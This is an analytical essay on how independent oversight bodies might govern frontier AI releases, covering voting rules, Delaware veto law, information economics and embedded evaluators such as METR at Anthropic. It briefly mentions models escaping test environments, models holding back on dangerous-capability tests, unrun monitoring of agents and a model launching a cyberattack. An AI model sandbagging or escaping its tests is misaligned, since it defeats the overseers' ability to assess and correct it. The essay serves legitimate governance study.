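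Incentive contracts have a stronger basis in theory than in practice. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that tying a central banker's pay to actual inflation can remove the extra inflation even if she knows things about the economy that the government doesn't. An AI body has no comparable figure to tie pay to. Suppose a member would forfeit $2 million of deferred pay after a catastrophe. Approving a model with a 1% risk of catastrophe would cost him $20,000 on average, and the company could secretly reimburse him. According to Rotondi, Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff had the same worry about central banks, that a government might secretly compensate its banker for the penalty.

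The contract could instead tie members' pay to more frequent events, such as models escaping from their test environments. But a member who lost money for each reported escape would have a reason not to look for them. Flat pay seems safer, even though it gives members no financial reason to be careful.

### Should any two members be able to block a release?

The voting rule can make a body more cautious without changing anybody's preferences. Suppose five members agree on how risky each model is, but the highest risks they will accept are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. If a majority can approve a release, a model with a 2% risk passes because three members accept it. If any two members can block a release, four must accept it, so no model with a risk above 1% passes.

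Now suppose the developer gradually replaces the most cautious members with allies who will approve anything.

| Allies appointed | Highest risk that passes by majority | Highest risk that passes if any two can block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% |
| One | 3% | 2% |
| Two | 4% | 3% |
| Three | No limit | 4% |
| Four | No limit | No limit |

If members serve staggered five-year terms and one seat opens each year, a developer that controls appointments needs three years to take over the body under majority rule, and four if any two members can block a decision. The extra year matters because safety policies can change quickly. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years. The table also shows that even the first ally weakens the body under both rules, so a blocking rule does not remove the need for independent appointments.

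A blocking rule also makes the body more likely to reject a harmless model by mistake. Suppose the members now have the same preferences, but each has a 20% chance of misjudging a model, independently of the others. A majority would approve 5.8% of dangerous models and reject 5.8% of harmless ones. If any two members could block a model, the body would approve only 0.7% of dangerous models but reject 26.3% of harmless ones.

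The better rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If half of all models were dangerous, the blocking rule would be better when releasing a dangerous model did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a harmless one. If only one model in twenty were dangerous, releasing it would have to do more than 76 times as much harm. The harm may well be that great if a model could help start an epidemic, but it almost certainly isn't if the model only writes slightly more convincing spam. A body could therefore decide ordinary cases by majority and let any two members block a model that crosses a threshold for severe harm.

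The members will probably all read the same file from the same company, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the file leaves out the crucial test, all five may approve the model, which would then pass under any voting rule.

An empty seat has the same effect as a member who fails to act. If blocking a release takes two votes against it, the developer gains by leaving seats vacant. But if a release needs four votes in favour, the developer has a reason to fill seats quickly, though preferably with allies.

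### Can a Delaware company give an outsider a veto?

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law puts the board of directors in charge of a company's business, unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A contract that lets an outsider block the board's decisions may conflict with that section.

The leading case concerns an agreement that the investment bank Moelis & Company signed in 2014, giving its founder, Ken Moelis, the right to approve or reject most company decisions. A pension fund that owned stock in the bank later sued. According to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026), the fund argued that the agreement interfered with the board's management of the company, and the Delaware Court of Chancery held the agreement invalid in February 2024. By July, the Delaware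 General Assembly had passed *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which added section 122(18) to allow agreements of this kind.

In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the fund had sued too late. The agreement was nine years old, and the court applied a three-year limit (Mondaq, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*). Such limits protect a "voidable" act but not a "void" one. An act is voidable if the company had a lawful way to reach the same result, even if it chose the wrong one (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026). The court didn't decide whether the agreement had been valid when Moelis signed it. It also avoided ruling on the substance of section 122(18) (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis*, 2026).

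Section 122(18) applies despite section 141(a). The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) explains that a company may now promise its current or prospective stockholders, by contract, that it won't take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of one or more "persons or bodies". In return, the company must receive at least a minimum payment or other benefit set by the board. The contract can't override the company's certificate of incorporation or include terms that state law would forbid in the certificate.

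An AI developer could probably use this section to give an outside body a veto by signing a contract with a nonprofit that owns its stock and naming the nonprofit's safety committee as the body that must consent. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company, so a contract between them could fit the section. A research institute that owned no stock, and didn't plan to, would fall outside it. The institute's veto might still be valid, but that would depend on the older law that the Supreme Court left unsettled. Selling the institute one share or writing the veto into the certificate of incorporation seems an easy way to reduce the doubt.

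No Delaware court appears to have tested a veto over AI models. The Moelis decision gives such a veto some indirect protection, because stockholders who wait too long may lose the chance to challenge it. Cooley expects the ruling to make challenges to the basic validity of these agreements harder in practice (*Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred*, 2026).

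Even a valid contract may not protect the oversight body's authority, because both sides can agree to change it. OpenAI's two boards overlap so much that largely the same people could approve an amendment for each side, although the duty to notify California's attorney general helps. Perino cites two studies that found delegation more credible when several parties with different interests can each block a change. A developer could therefore require its oversight body, its stockholders and an outside institution all to consent to any amendment.

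The contract should also let the body ask a court to stop a release. Without that right, the body might have to seek compensation afterwards, and it would struggle to prove how much money it had lost. The developer could also promise to wait a fixed period, perhaps ten days, whenever the body objects, so that a court has time to hear the case before the developer publishes the model's weights.

### Who can remove the members?

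One objection to these protections is that a body is unaccountable if nobody can remove its members. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone defended such independence in 2001 by distinguishing agents from trustees. An agent carries out someone else's wishes, so whoever appoints her should be able to correct and dismiss her. People appoint a trustee because they fear what they may want later, so she has to be free to act against those later wishes. An AI oversight body that enforces a developer's promise is a trustee in this sense, so letting the developer dismiss its members would defeat the purpose.

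Majone's distinction explains why the developer shouldn't control the members, but independence doesn't guarantee that they will be wise or honest. For Eggertsson and Le Borgne (2005), the main drawback of delegating to an independent official is that the public may be stuck with an incompetent one on a long contract. The members may also come to value their independence for its own sake. Cargill (2016), in *The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, accused the Federal Reserve of invoking an "independence defense" whenever someone proposed a reform it disliked. A self-selecting AI body could respond to criticism in the same way, and unlike the Fed, it would have no elected Congress above it.

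One reply is that the body can only block, so it can't launch a dangerous product or spend the company's money. This limits the damage it can do, but keeping a useful medical model from patients for a year could still cause serious harm. Caputo acknowledged that safety structures with this kind of independence add friction and take resources from AI's benefits. He also thought that democratic oversight served the public better than a company's internal rules.

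A better reply is to separate the power to set the body's goal from the power to decide individual cases. McCallum wanted Congress to choose a price index and tell the Federal Reserve to keep it roughly constant, leaving the Fed to decide how. If a legislature set the maximum risk for AI models in the same way, critics could compare the members' reasons for their decisions with a public standard. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, contrasted New Zealand, which had clear procedures for setting targets and holding its central bank to account, with Europe, where reformers had emphasised political independence and paid too little attention to accountability.

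The power to remove members could also belong to someone who doesn't profit from releasing the model. A state attorney general might ask a court to dismiss a member for taking bribes, hiding a conflict of interest or refusing to do the work, but not for voting against a popular model. Attorneys general are often elected politicians with donors and ambitions of their own, but they would at least have to make their case in public before a judge. An honest member with poor judgement would stay until her term ended, which is a reason to prefer five-year terms to the Federal Reserve's fourteen.

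## Does a body that disagrees with the developer learn less from it?

Cautious members make a developer's safety promise more credible, but they get most of their information about a new AI model from the developer, which wants to release it. The developer may keep quiet about doubts it would mention to a more sympathetic body if it expects the members to treat every doubt as a reason to say no. How much this hurts the body depends on whether it can check what the developer says.

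### When the body has only the developer's word

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a listener who must act on what a better-informed speaker with different preferences says. Ottaviani (2000) works through their standard example in *The Economics of Advice*, and it can be applied to AI. Let x be how safe a new AI model is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer knows x, while the body thinks every value equally likely. The body chooses a, the amount of freedom to give the model, where 0 means keeping it in the laboratory and 1 means releasing it to everyone. The body wants a to equal x, and the developer wants a to equal x + b, so b measures the difference in their preferences. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between a and the value it wants.

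The body can't trust the developer to report x exactly. If it did, a developer whose model was at 0.5 would report 0.5 + b and get exactly what it wanted. But the body can believe a vaguer report. If the developer can only say "low" or "high", it can exaggerate only by saying "high" when x is low, and that may give the model more freedom than even the developer wants.

Suppose b is 0.1. "Low" then covers values from 0 to 0.3, and the body responds with the midpoint, 0.15. "High" covers 0.3 to 1, and the body responds with 0.65. A developer whose model is at 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Below 0.3 it prefers to say "low" and above 0.3 "high", so it tells the truth.

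The same reasoning makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b. N categories fit on the scale only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the developer can send three distinct messages. With b = 0.1, it can send two. Once b reaches 0.25, nothing the developer says can inform the body. With b = 0.3, for example, the left side is 1.2 even for two categories.

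The body learns more when the developer reports that its model is dangerous than when it reports that the model is safe. When b is 0.05, the lowest category (most dangerous) runs from 0 to 0.13 and the highest (safest) from 0.47 to 1. A developer that reports the lowest category therefore tells the body quite precisely how dangerous its model is, while the highest category covers more than half the scale.

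A developer's public statements may be more informative than its private ones. Ottaviani considered an adviser who can't tell whether a listener is sceptical or takes advice literally. If half the listeners take it literally and the adviser's bias, b, is 0.1, the adviser can report a value 0.2 too high. Sceptical listeners subtract 0.2 and learn the truth, while the others believe the exaggeration. An oversight body could learn in the same way from a developer's published safety report, but only because the report misleads some of the public.

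### Should the body let the developer decide?

If the body learns so little from what the developer says, it might do better to let the developer decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a decision-maker should let a better-informed party decide, rather than ask it for advice, unless the conflict between them is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. The table applies Ottaviani's formulas to the AI example. Each figure is the typical distance (the root mean square) between the freedom the AI model gets and the freedom the body would have chosen if it had known x.

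| Difference in preferences (b) | Body listens, then decides | Developer decides | Developer decides, up to a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.176 | 0.100 | 0.093 |
| 0.3 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.232 |

When the difference is small, letting the developer decide misses the body's ideal by only b, which is less than the body would miss it by if it relied on vague reports. When b is 0.3, the body does slightly better by ignoring the developer and choosing 0.5 every time. Letting the developer choose anything up to a cap works best in every row. The developer's choice below the cap still uses what it knows, even when it can't tell the body anything believable.

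But these figures don't include the credibility the developer would lose by taking the decision back. The developer has to weigh that loss against the disadvantages of an ill-informed body.

A veto may not solve the problem. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. The example suggests one difficulty. If x is 0.6 and the developer proposes 0.7, accepting puts the body 0.1 from its ideal, while locking the model away puts it 0.6 away, so the developer knows that the body would be foolish to use its veto. Marino replied to Dessein in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007), arguing that a veto can beat delegation, no matter how much the parties' preferences differ, if it leads the informed party to drop poor proposals that it would otherwise have made.

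*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) cites Tymofiy Mylovanov's result that a decision-maker with a veto can achieve the best outcome by carefully choosing what happens after a veto. If a vetoed AI model were released only to a limited group of trusted customers, at 0.55 on the scale, the body would gain by vetoing the proposal of 0.7.

Garfagnini and colleagues studied decisions with only two options, accept or reject. Suppose half of all AI models are dangerous, and the body thinks releasing a dangerous one is three times as bad as releasing a harmless one is good. The developer sees a test score between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for harmless models. With one of the paper's score distributions, the body would want to release models that score above 0.75. A developer that values the benefits twice as highly as the body does would release those above 0.6. The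 body is better off following that developer's recommendation than rejecting everything. If the developer values the benefits more than three times as highly, the body does better to reject every model.

A body with no information of its own therefore either approves whatever the developer recommends or blocks everything. In the earlier example based on Rogoff, the best body was about three times as cautious as the developer, which is close to the point where this one stops listening to the developer, though the numbers are invented. A body with its own evidence can do better. Garfagnini and colleagues found that it should keep the power to decide, follow its own evidence when it is clearly favorable or clearly unfavorable, and take the developer's advice in between. They also found that this works better than requiring separate yes votes from both sides, because the developer can be less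 careful when it knows the body must also agree.

If the body keeps the decision, that may also affect what the developer tries to find out. Deimen and Szalay (2017) compared taking an expert's advice with delegating the decision to the expert, when the expert chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision studies what is best for himself. If someone else will decide, that person discounts advice based only on the expert's interests, and in some cases this leads the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both. In those cases, taking the expert's advice works better than delegating.

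The body could also hear from the developer through a third party. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a working paper, describes a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one. A senior official whose bias is opposite to the junior's can help the minister by passing on only part of what the junior says, which gives the junior less reason to distort the information. A panel of reviewers known to be very cautious might play the senior official's role between an AI developer and the body.

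### Why would a developer hand over bad test results?

The developer's situation changes if it can prove what it says. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately began a line of research that assumes people can withhold information but can't lie about it, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains.

Suppose the developer has test results that prove the value of x. If the body assumed that a silent developer had an average model, at 0.5, every developer with a better result would show it. Only developers below 0.5 would then stay silent, and their average is 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would show their results too. The same reasoning applies again at each lower average, until only the developer with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by speaking. A sceptical body can therefore learn x exactly, even when b is 0.3 and it could learn nothing from the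 developer's unsupported word.

This argument depends on several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful for frontier AI.

| Assumption | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| The body knows that the developer has the evidence | The developer may not have run the test, or may not understand the result |
| The developer can withhold evidence but not misstate it | The body may see only the developer's summary |
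| The developer doesn't control which evidence exists | It designs the tests and decides when to stop |
| Everyone agrees which results are bad | A model that fails a dangerous task may be incapable, or may be holding back |
| Showing evidence costs nothing | Details may help rivals or attackers |
| The body assumes the worst about silence | Members may not want to block a model without proof of danger |

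*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that listeners can no longer count on full disclosure when they are unsure what the speaker knows. In the AI example, if there is a 50% chance that the developer has no results, it can hide any result below 0.41, because the body can't tell a developer with bad results from one with none. Even if there is a 99% chance that the developer has results, it can hide those below 0.09. Results this low come from the most dangerous models, which the body most needs to know about.

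Controlling the tests also benefits the developer. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time, a developer that tries ten independent versions of it has an 89% chance of getting at least one favourable result. It could then show the body only that result without lying.

### A stricter body can get more research, up to a point

Someone also has to pay for evidence before anyone can disclose it. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm, such as a drug company, that pays for research to try to persuade an approver. Both sides see the results as they arrive and revise the probability that the product is good. The firm profits from approval whether or not the product is good, while the approver gains from a good product and loses from a bad one. The approver approves the product if the probability reaches an upper limit. If it falls to a lower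 limit, the firm gives up because approval is no longer worth pursuing.

If the upper limit rises, a firm with promising results must do more research to win approval, while a firm with disappointing results gives up sooner because approval is further away. The table applies a simplified version of these equations, without discounting, to an AI model that is equally likely at the start to be harmless or dangerous. The cost of research is set so that a developer facing a 90% standard gives up when the probability that the model is harmless falls to 20%.

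| Probability of harmlessness the body requires | Probability at which the developer gives up | Average research (first row = 100) | Harmless models approved | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 100 | 77% | 8.6% |
| 95% | 25% | 106 | 68% | 3.6% |
| 97% | 29% | 103 | 60% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 39% | 74 | 36% | 0.4% |

As the body becomes stricter, the average amount of research rises slightly and then falls. If the body requires more than about 99.6%, the developer does no research. A very strict body lets through few dangerous models, but it learns less about the models it turns away, some of which were harmless.

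A body is likely to ask for too much evidence because the developer pays to produce it. Members who are 97% sure may want one more test, and then another. If the developer expects this, it may give up its research early or never start. Henry and Ottaviani found that both sides gain if the approver announces its standard in advance and makes it more lenient than the one it would insist on case by case. In the AI example, if the body considers a dangerous release nine times as bad as a harmless release is good, it does best to announce a standard between 97% and 98%. Waiting does the body no harm here, so if it could always ask for more, it would hold out for certainty and the developer wouldn't do any research.

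Henry and Ottaviani also considered a firm that can apply only once and an approver that must answer immediately. The firm stops its research as soon as the approver is just willing to approve. When research is expensive enough, this arrangement can still be best for the two sides combined, because the firm abandons fewer good products. When research is cheap and delay does little harm, an announced standard works better.

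Under the single-application rule, there is another reason besides credibility to want strict members. An official who counts the firm's profits as well as the public's interests will approve a doubtful product as soon as the two together outweigh the danger. The firm does just enough research to reach that point, where approval brings no net benefit to society, so the research is wasted. Henry and Ottaviani found that society can gain by giving the decision to a tougher person who ignores the firm's profits, because that person either gets stronger evidence or discourages the firm from starting. OpenAI's directors, who must leave stockholders' interests out of safety decisions, are in a similar position if they apply that duty strictly.

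A developer may welcome more testing if it disagrees with the body about the facts. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* proves that each side expects a more informative test to move the other's opinion, on average, closer to its own. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, while the body thinks 50%. If both agree that a test is right 80% of the time, the developer expects the body's estimate to average about 36% after the test. With a test that is right 95% of the time, it expects an average of about 18%. A developer that believes its model is safe therefore has a reason to pay for the better test. Members of the body who share the developer's preferences but disagree with it about the facts may get more evidence from it than members who accept less risk.

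### Getting evidence out of the developer

A right to raw evidence lets the body check results for itself. The right should cover test logs, failed runs and the start and end dates of testing, as well as finished reports. Henry and Ottaviani note that their results still hold if the firm sees the evidence first, provided the firm can prove what it discloses and the approver knows how long the research lasted. A developer that tested a model for six weeks but hands over only two weeks of results should have to explain the gap.

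If a developer must run specified tests, it can't avoid bad news by not looking. The body should choose the tests before it sees any results, fix the number of attempts and require the developer to report all of them. It should also say what results would be good enough, so the developer has a reason to finish. A fixed list can miss dangers nobody thought of, so the body should be able to add a test if it explains what new concern the test addresses.

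Employees can tell the body about results that management would prefer to keep quiet. Their preferences may also be closer than management's to those of the body's members, in which case even their unverifiable statements carry more information. But an engineer who owns a lot of the company's stock may be as biased as the chief executive, and a dismissed employee may exaggerate in the other direction. An employee's report is therefore a better reason to demand the logs than to block a release. The company needs to protect people who report in good faith but turn out to be wrong, or only those with proof will come forward.

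Penalties for concealment deter developers more when the body is likely to discover it. Suppose hiding a result would bring a release forward by ten weeks, and each week is worth $10 million to the developer. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to remove the incentive. If protected reports from employees raise the chance to 50%, it has to exceed only $200 million. The penalty should apply only to hiding bad results, because a developer fined for finding bad results will look for fewer of them.

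### How much caution can the body afford?

The example based on Rogoff assumed that the body observes e, the unforeseen cost of caution. With m, k and v all equal to 1, the developer's expected loss was lowest, at 0.87, when the weight n that the body put on benefits was about 0.31. Suppose instead that the body learns only a share q of the variation in e. The expected loss becomes

1 + n²/2 − qn/(1 + n)².

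If the body learns half the variation regardless of its preferences, the best n falls to about 0.22. More caution is warranted in this case because flexibility is less useful to a body that doesn't know when to use it.

The opposite may be true if the developer confides only in people like itself. Suppose it tells the body everything when n is at least 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The developer should then choose members with n = 0.5, who are twice as cautious as itself instead of three times, for a loss of 0.90. But if it would confide only in members with n of at least 0.8, choosing such members would give a loss of 1.07, and it would do better with members who care only about risk, who give a loss of 1.00. Those members never adjust to e, so the developer's silence doesn't affect their decisions.

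If the body can obtain the evidence without the developer's goodwill, the best n returns to 0.31. When the developer would confide in members with n = 0.5, this lowers its loss only from 0.90 to 0.87. The public has more at stake. If it gives benefits half the weight the developer does, its expected loss is 0.54 with fully informed members at n = 0.5, 0.47 with fully informed members at n = 0.31, and 0.50 with members who care only about risk and learn nothing. A developer might therefore be content to appoint more sympathetic members instead of giving the body strong rights to evidence, even when the public would prefer a body that ignored the developer.

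## How much technical expertise does the body need, and where can it get it?

A right to see the developer's test logs is of little use to a body whose members can't tell what is missing from them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the legal right to decide and a subordinate who proposes projects. Both can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. If the superior learns enough, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she approves the subordinate's proposal, because overruling him blindly could leave her with something worse. He then has real authority, even though she could still overrule him.

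Let E be the chance that the superior understands the projects, e the chance that the subordinate does, and α the chance that they both prefer the same one. If her preferred project is worth B to her and any other acceptable project is worth nothing, her expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

### A board that understands one proposal in five

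If each member of an oversight board gives it ten hours a month, and properly understanding a release plan takes forty hours, each member can understand three plans a year, or one in five if the developer sends fifteen.

Suppose a developer sends a board 100 plans, and the board understands only 20 of them. If it understood all of them, it would approve 60 unchanged and correct 40. Among the 20 it understands, it finds 8 that it dislikes and corrects them. It approves the 80 it doesn't understand as they stand, including 32 that it would otherwise have corrected. The board therefore gets the result it wants 68% of the time, compared with 60% if it had no authority.

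A stricter board might refuse the 80 plans it didn't understand. That would block every bad plan, but also 48 of the 60 good ones. With more expertise, the first board would approve fewer dangerous models and the stricter one would block fewer harmless ones.

The board could also make better use of the expertise it has. If it reviewed only half as many plans in the same time, it would understand 40% of them and get its way 76% of the time. It could reach the same 76% with all 100 plans if its staff could pick out the suspicious ones, so that 16 of the 20 it studied needed correcting instead of 8. Board members should also start following a model while the developer is still training it. Aghion and Tirole observed that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it, because they have no time left to investigate.

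A well-informed superior has one disadvantage in this model. The more often she overrules the subordinate, the less he gains from working out a good proposal. If E rises from 20% to 50%, his gain from extra effort falls by three eighths. An AI developer might likewise put less work into its release plans if the board kept redesigning them. The board can limit this loss of effort by asking for better safeguards and leaving the developer to design them.

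### What do members need to understand?

The body's members need to understand a test result and how uncertain it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, and it was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Members don't have to be able to repeat the analysis, but they should know to ask how much the result depends on the method.

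It is harder to notice a test that nobody ran. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI had not run its monitoring software on the agents it was testing. Someone who didn't know such software existed would not have noticed the gap from a summary of other test results.

Members also have to question the developer's threat model, its account of who might cause harm and how. If a file on cyberattacks discusses only human criminals, a member should ask what happens if the model itself starts the attack. They need to understand security as well, because limits on what customers can do with a model won't stop a thief who has copied its weights.

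Judging an organisation takes a different kind of experience. Someone who has managed airline safety might be quicker than an AI researcher to ask who was allowed to stop OpenAI's tests and whether doing so would have harmed that person's career.

Staff can rerun tests, search logs and look for security flaws, but members have to decide for themselves which questions matter and whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. They also need enough knowledge to challenge their staff. Otherwise real authority passes to the staff, as it does to the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model. A five-member body might include two people who have built or tested advanced AI models, so that each can catch the other's mistakes, along with a security specialist and someone who has run safety in another dangerous industry.

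### Why would members make the effort?

Members with the right skills may still not study the material. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, model when civil servants become experts in their subject. In their model, "zealots" care about what policy achieves, while "slackers" care only about material rewards. A legislature decides how much freedom to give an official, who then decides whether to study. Much of what he learns is useful only in that job, so he studies only if he expects to stay and has enough discretion to steer policy in the direction he prefers. Slackers never study, because they gain nothing from steering policy.

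The legislature gets either officials who know little and soon leave, or experts with their own aims. It can't get experts who faithfully carry out its wishes, the "neutral competence" that civil service reformers hoped for.

Suppose a member of an AI oversight body would need 200 hours of unpaid study to understand one developer's systems, and could then improve three decisions a year. If she would be willing to spend 50 hours to improve one decision, the knowledge is worth 150 hours a year to her. She will study if she expects to serve for two years, but not for only one. If the body can only give advice and management follows half of it, the knowledge is worth 75 hours a year, and she will study only if she expects to serve for at least three years. A member who doesn't care about the decisions won't study, no matter how long he serves.

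The model leaves out professional pride, which makes some people work hard on questions they have no stake in. It also applies only to knowledge that is worth less outside the job. The labour market already rewards people for learning how to train AI models, so a body can hire someone with that skill. But its members would have to learn for themselves how a particular developer's safety team works.

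Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied an adviser and a decision-maker who want the same thing but start with different opinions about the facts. They found that the more the adviser disagrees with the decision-maker, the more reason she has to gather evidence, but also to be selective about what she reveals. The decision-maker does best with an adviser who disagrees somewhat.

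Suppose the body's members think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and would block it if their estimate rose above 20%. A bad result from a test that is right 80% of the time would raise their estimate to about 31%. An adviser who agrees with them expects a bad result 26% of the time. An adviser who thinks the chance of danger is 40% expects one 44% of the time, so she sees a better chance of changing their minds. But if the result is reassuring, she may not mention it while she looks for another test that gives a bad result.

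Gailmard and Patty found that discretion encourages officials to learn, while Che and Kartik found that handing the decision to an adviser can discourage her from working. The findings differ because an official can't use his knowledge without some freedom to act, while an adviser can use hers to persuade somebody else. If she made the decision herself, she might simply act on her existing opinion. An oversight body can apply both findings by giving its members real power and long terms, and hiring some staff who disagree with them. It should require those staff, like the developer, to report every test they run.

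### Cautious experts or neutral generalists?

The table uses the earlier example based on Rogoff to give a rough comparison of caution and expertise. Its figures are the developer's expected losses. Cautious members are about three times as cautious as the developer (n = 0.31), and neutral members share the developer's preferences. The expert learns everything about the unforeseen cost of caution, and the generalist learns half of the variation in it.

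| Members | Ordinary surprises (v = 1) | Surprises twice as large (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious experts | 0.87 | 1.83 |
| Cautious generalists | 0.96 | 2.19 |
| Neutral experts | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Neutral generalists | 1.38 | 2.50 |

Cautious experts do best whether surprises are ordinary or large. If a developer can't find any, it should choose cautious generalists when surprises are ordinary and neutral experts when they are large. Frontier AI has produced some large surprises, which favours expertise. But if Gailmard and Patty are right, neutral experts may not stay expert for long, because they have little reason to keep learning about the developer's systems.

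The people who have studied AI's dangers most closely may be far more than three times as cautious as the developer, since many of them chose the subject because it worried them. They may also have trained together and share blind spots. Including an expert who sees less danger than the others do would give both sides a reason to look for evidence. That expert could still have a low tolerance for risk, because the disagreement would be about how large the danger is.

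### Where can the body find experts?

According to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A body can get technical help in five main ways, all of which leave it dependent on someone else.

| Source | Access to evidence | Cost | Main risk of capture |
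|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Whatever the body has a right to see | High, because AI companies pay well | Staff hope for a job with the developer |
| Staff lent by a developer | Already know the systems | Low | They will return to an employer that wants the release |
| Contracted evaluators | Usually enough for one set question | A fee for each project | They want the next contract |
| A government institute | Depends on the law or on voluntary agreements | Falls on taxpayers | Political pressure, and a need for developers' cooperation |
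| Evaluators embedded in the company | Close to an employee's | Salaries, office space and computing power | They could lose their access, and may come to see things as their colleagues do |

Staff lent by a developer can help explain how a system works, but they shouldn't judge whether it is safe. Government institutes can avoid commercial pressure only if they have their own experts and a right to see the evidence. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements, as Hatheway notes. People in the industry also doubt that it has the expertise or money to examine the newest models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

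An evaluator that takes no money from AI developers may still depend on them for access to their models. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported. If a company withdrew that access, METR would find its work much harder to do.

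A body probably needs a small staff of its own even if it buys most of its testing from others. Ten specialists at $600,000 a year each would cost $6 million, within the $10 million budget in the earlier endowment example. These specialists could choose the questions for outside evaluators, check the answers and notice if an evaluator had become too friendly with the developer. OpenAI's committee has no known staff of this kind.

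### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR.

METR's team at Anthropic has six people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These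 informal conversations may reveal doubts that employees leave out of reports.

Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. UA.News described OpenAI's version as a promise and named no evaluators for it.

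Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Reuters doesn't mention any power for METR to block a release. In the earlier ranking of roles, METR is therefore an auditor with unusually good access. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for stronger oversight by government, with mandatory testing by outside experts and a public agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported.

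METR's other recent work at Anthropic, separate from the embedded team, shows what good access can achieve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also found, according to KSL, that the public version of the report understated how much development was accelerating, which readers of that version could not have discovered for themselves.

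Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its assessment of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a road map" for going faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but not against showing them to an oversight body whose members have promised to keep them secret. If METR gave its full findings to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees would have expert help in deciding when to use their influence over the board.

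Six people may also be too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's study of acceleration took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. If six people each worked 45 weeks a year and did nothing else, they could complete about ten such studies a year. That might cover the main questions in each of Anthropic's risk reports, but it would leave little time for an unexpected incident. Krell's criticism is fair if people take the team's silence on a subject as approval, so METR should list what it didn't examine.

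Reuters also noted concerns that developers choose their own reviewers. An oversight body could instead choose the reviewers and decide when each placement ends. It could replace some of them about every two years, before they grew too close to the people they were assessing, though each replacement would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

### The case for continuous supervision

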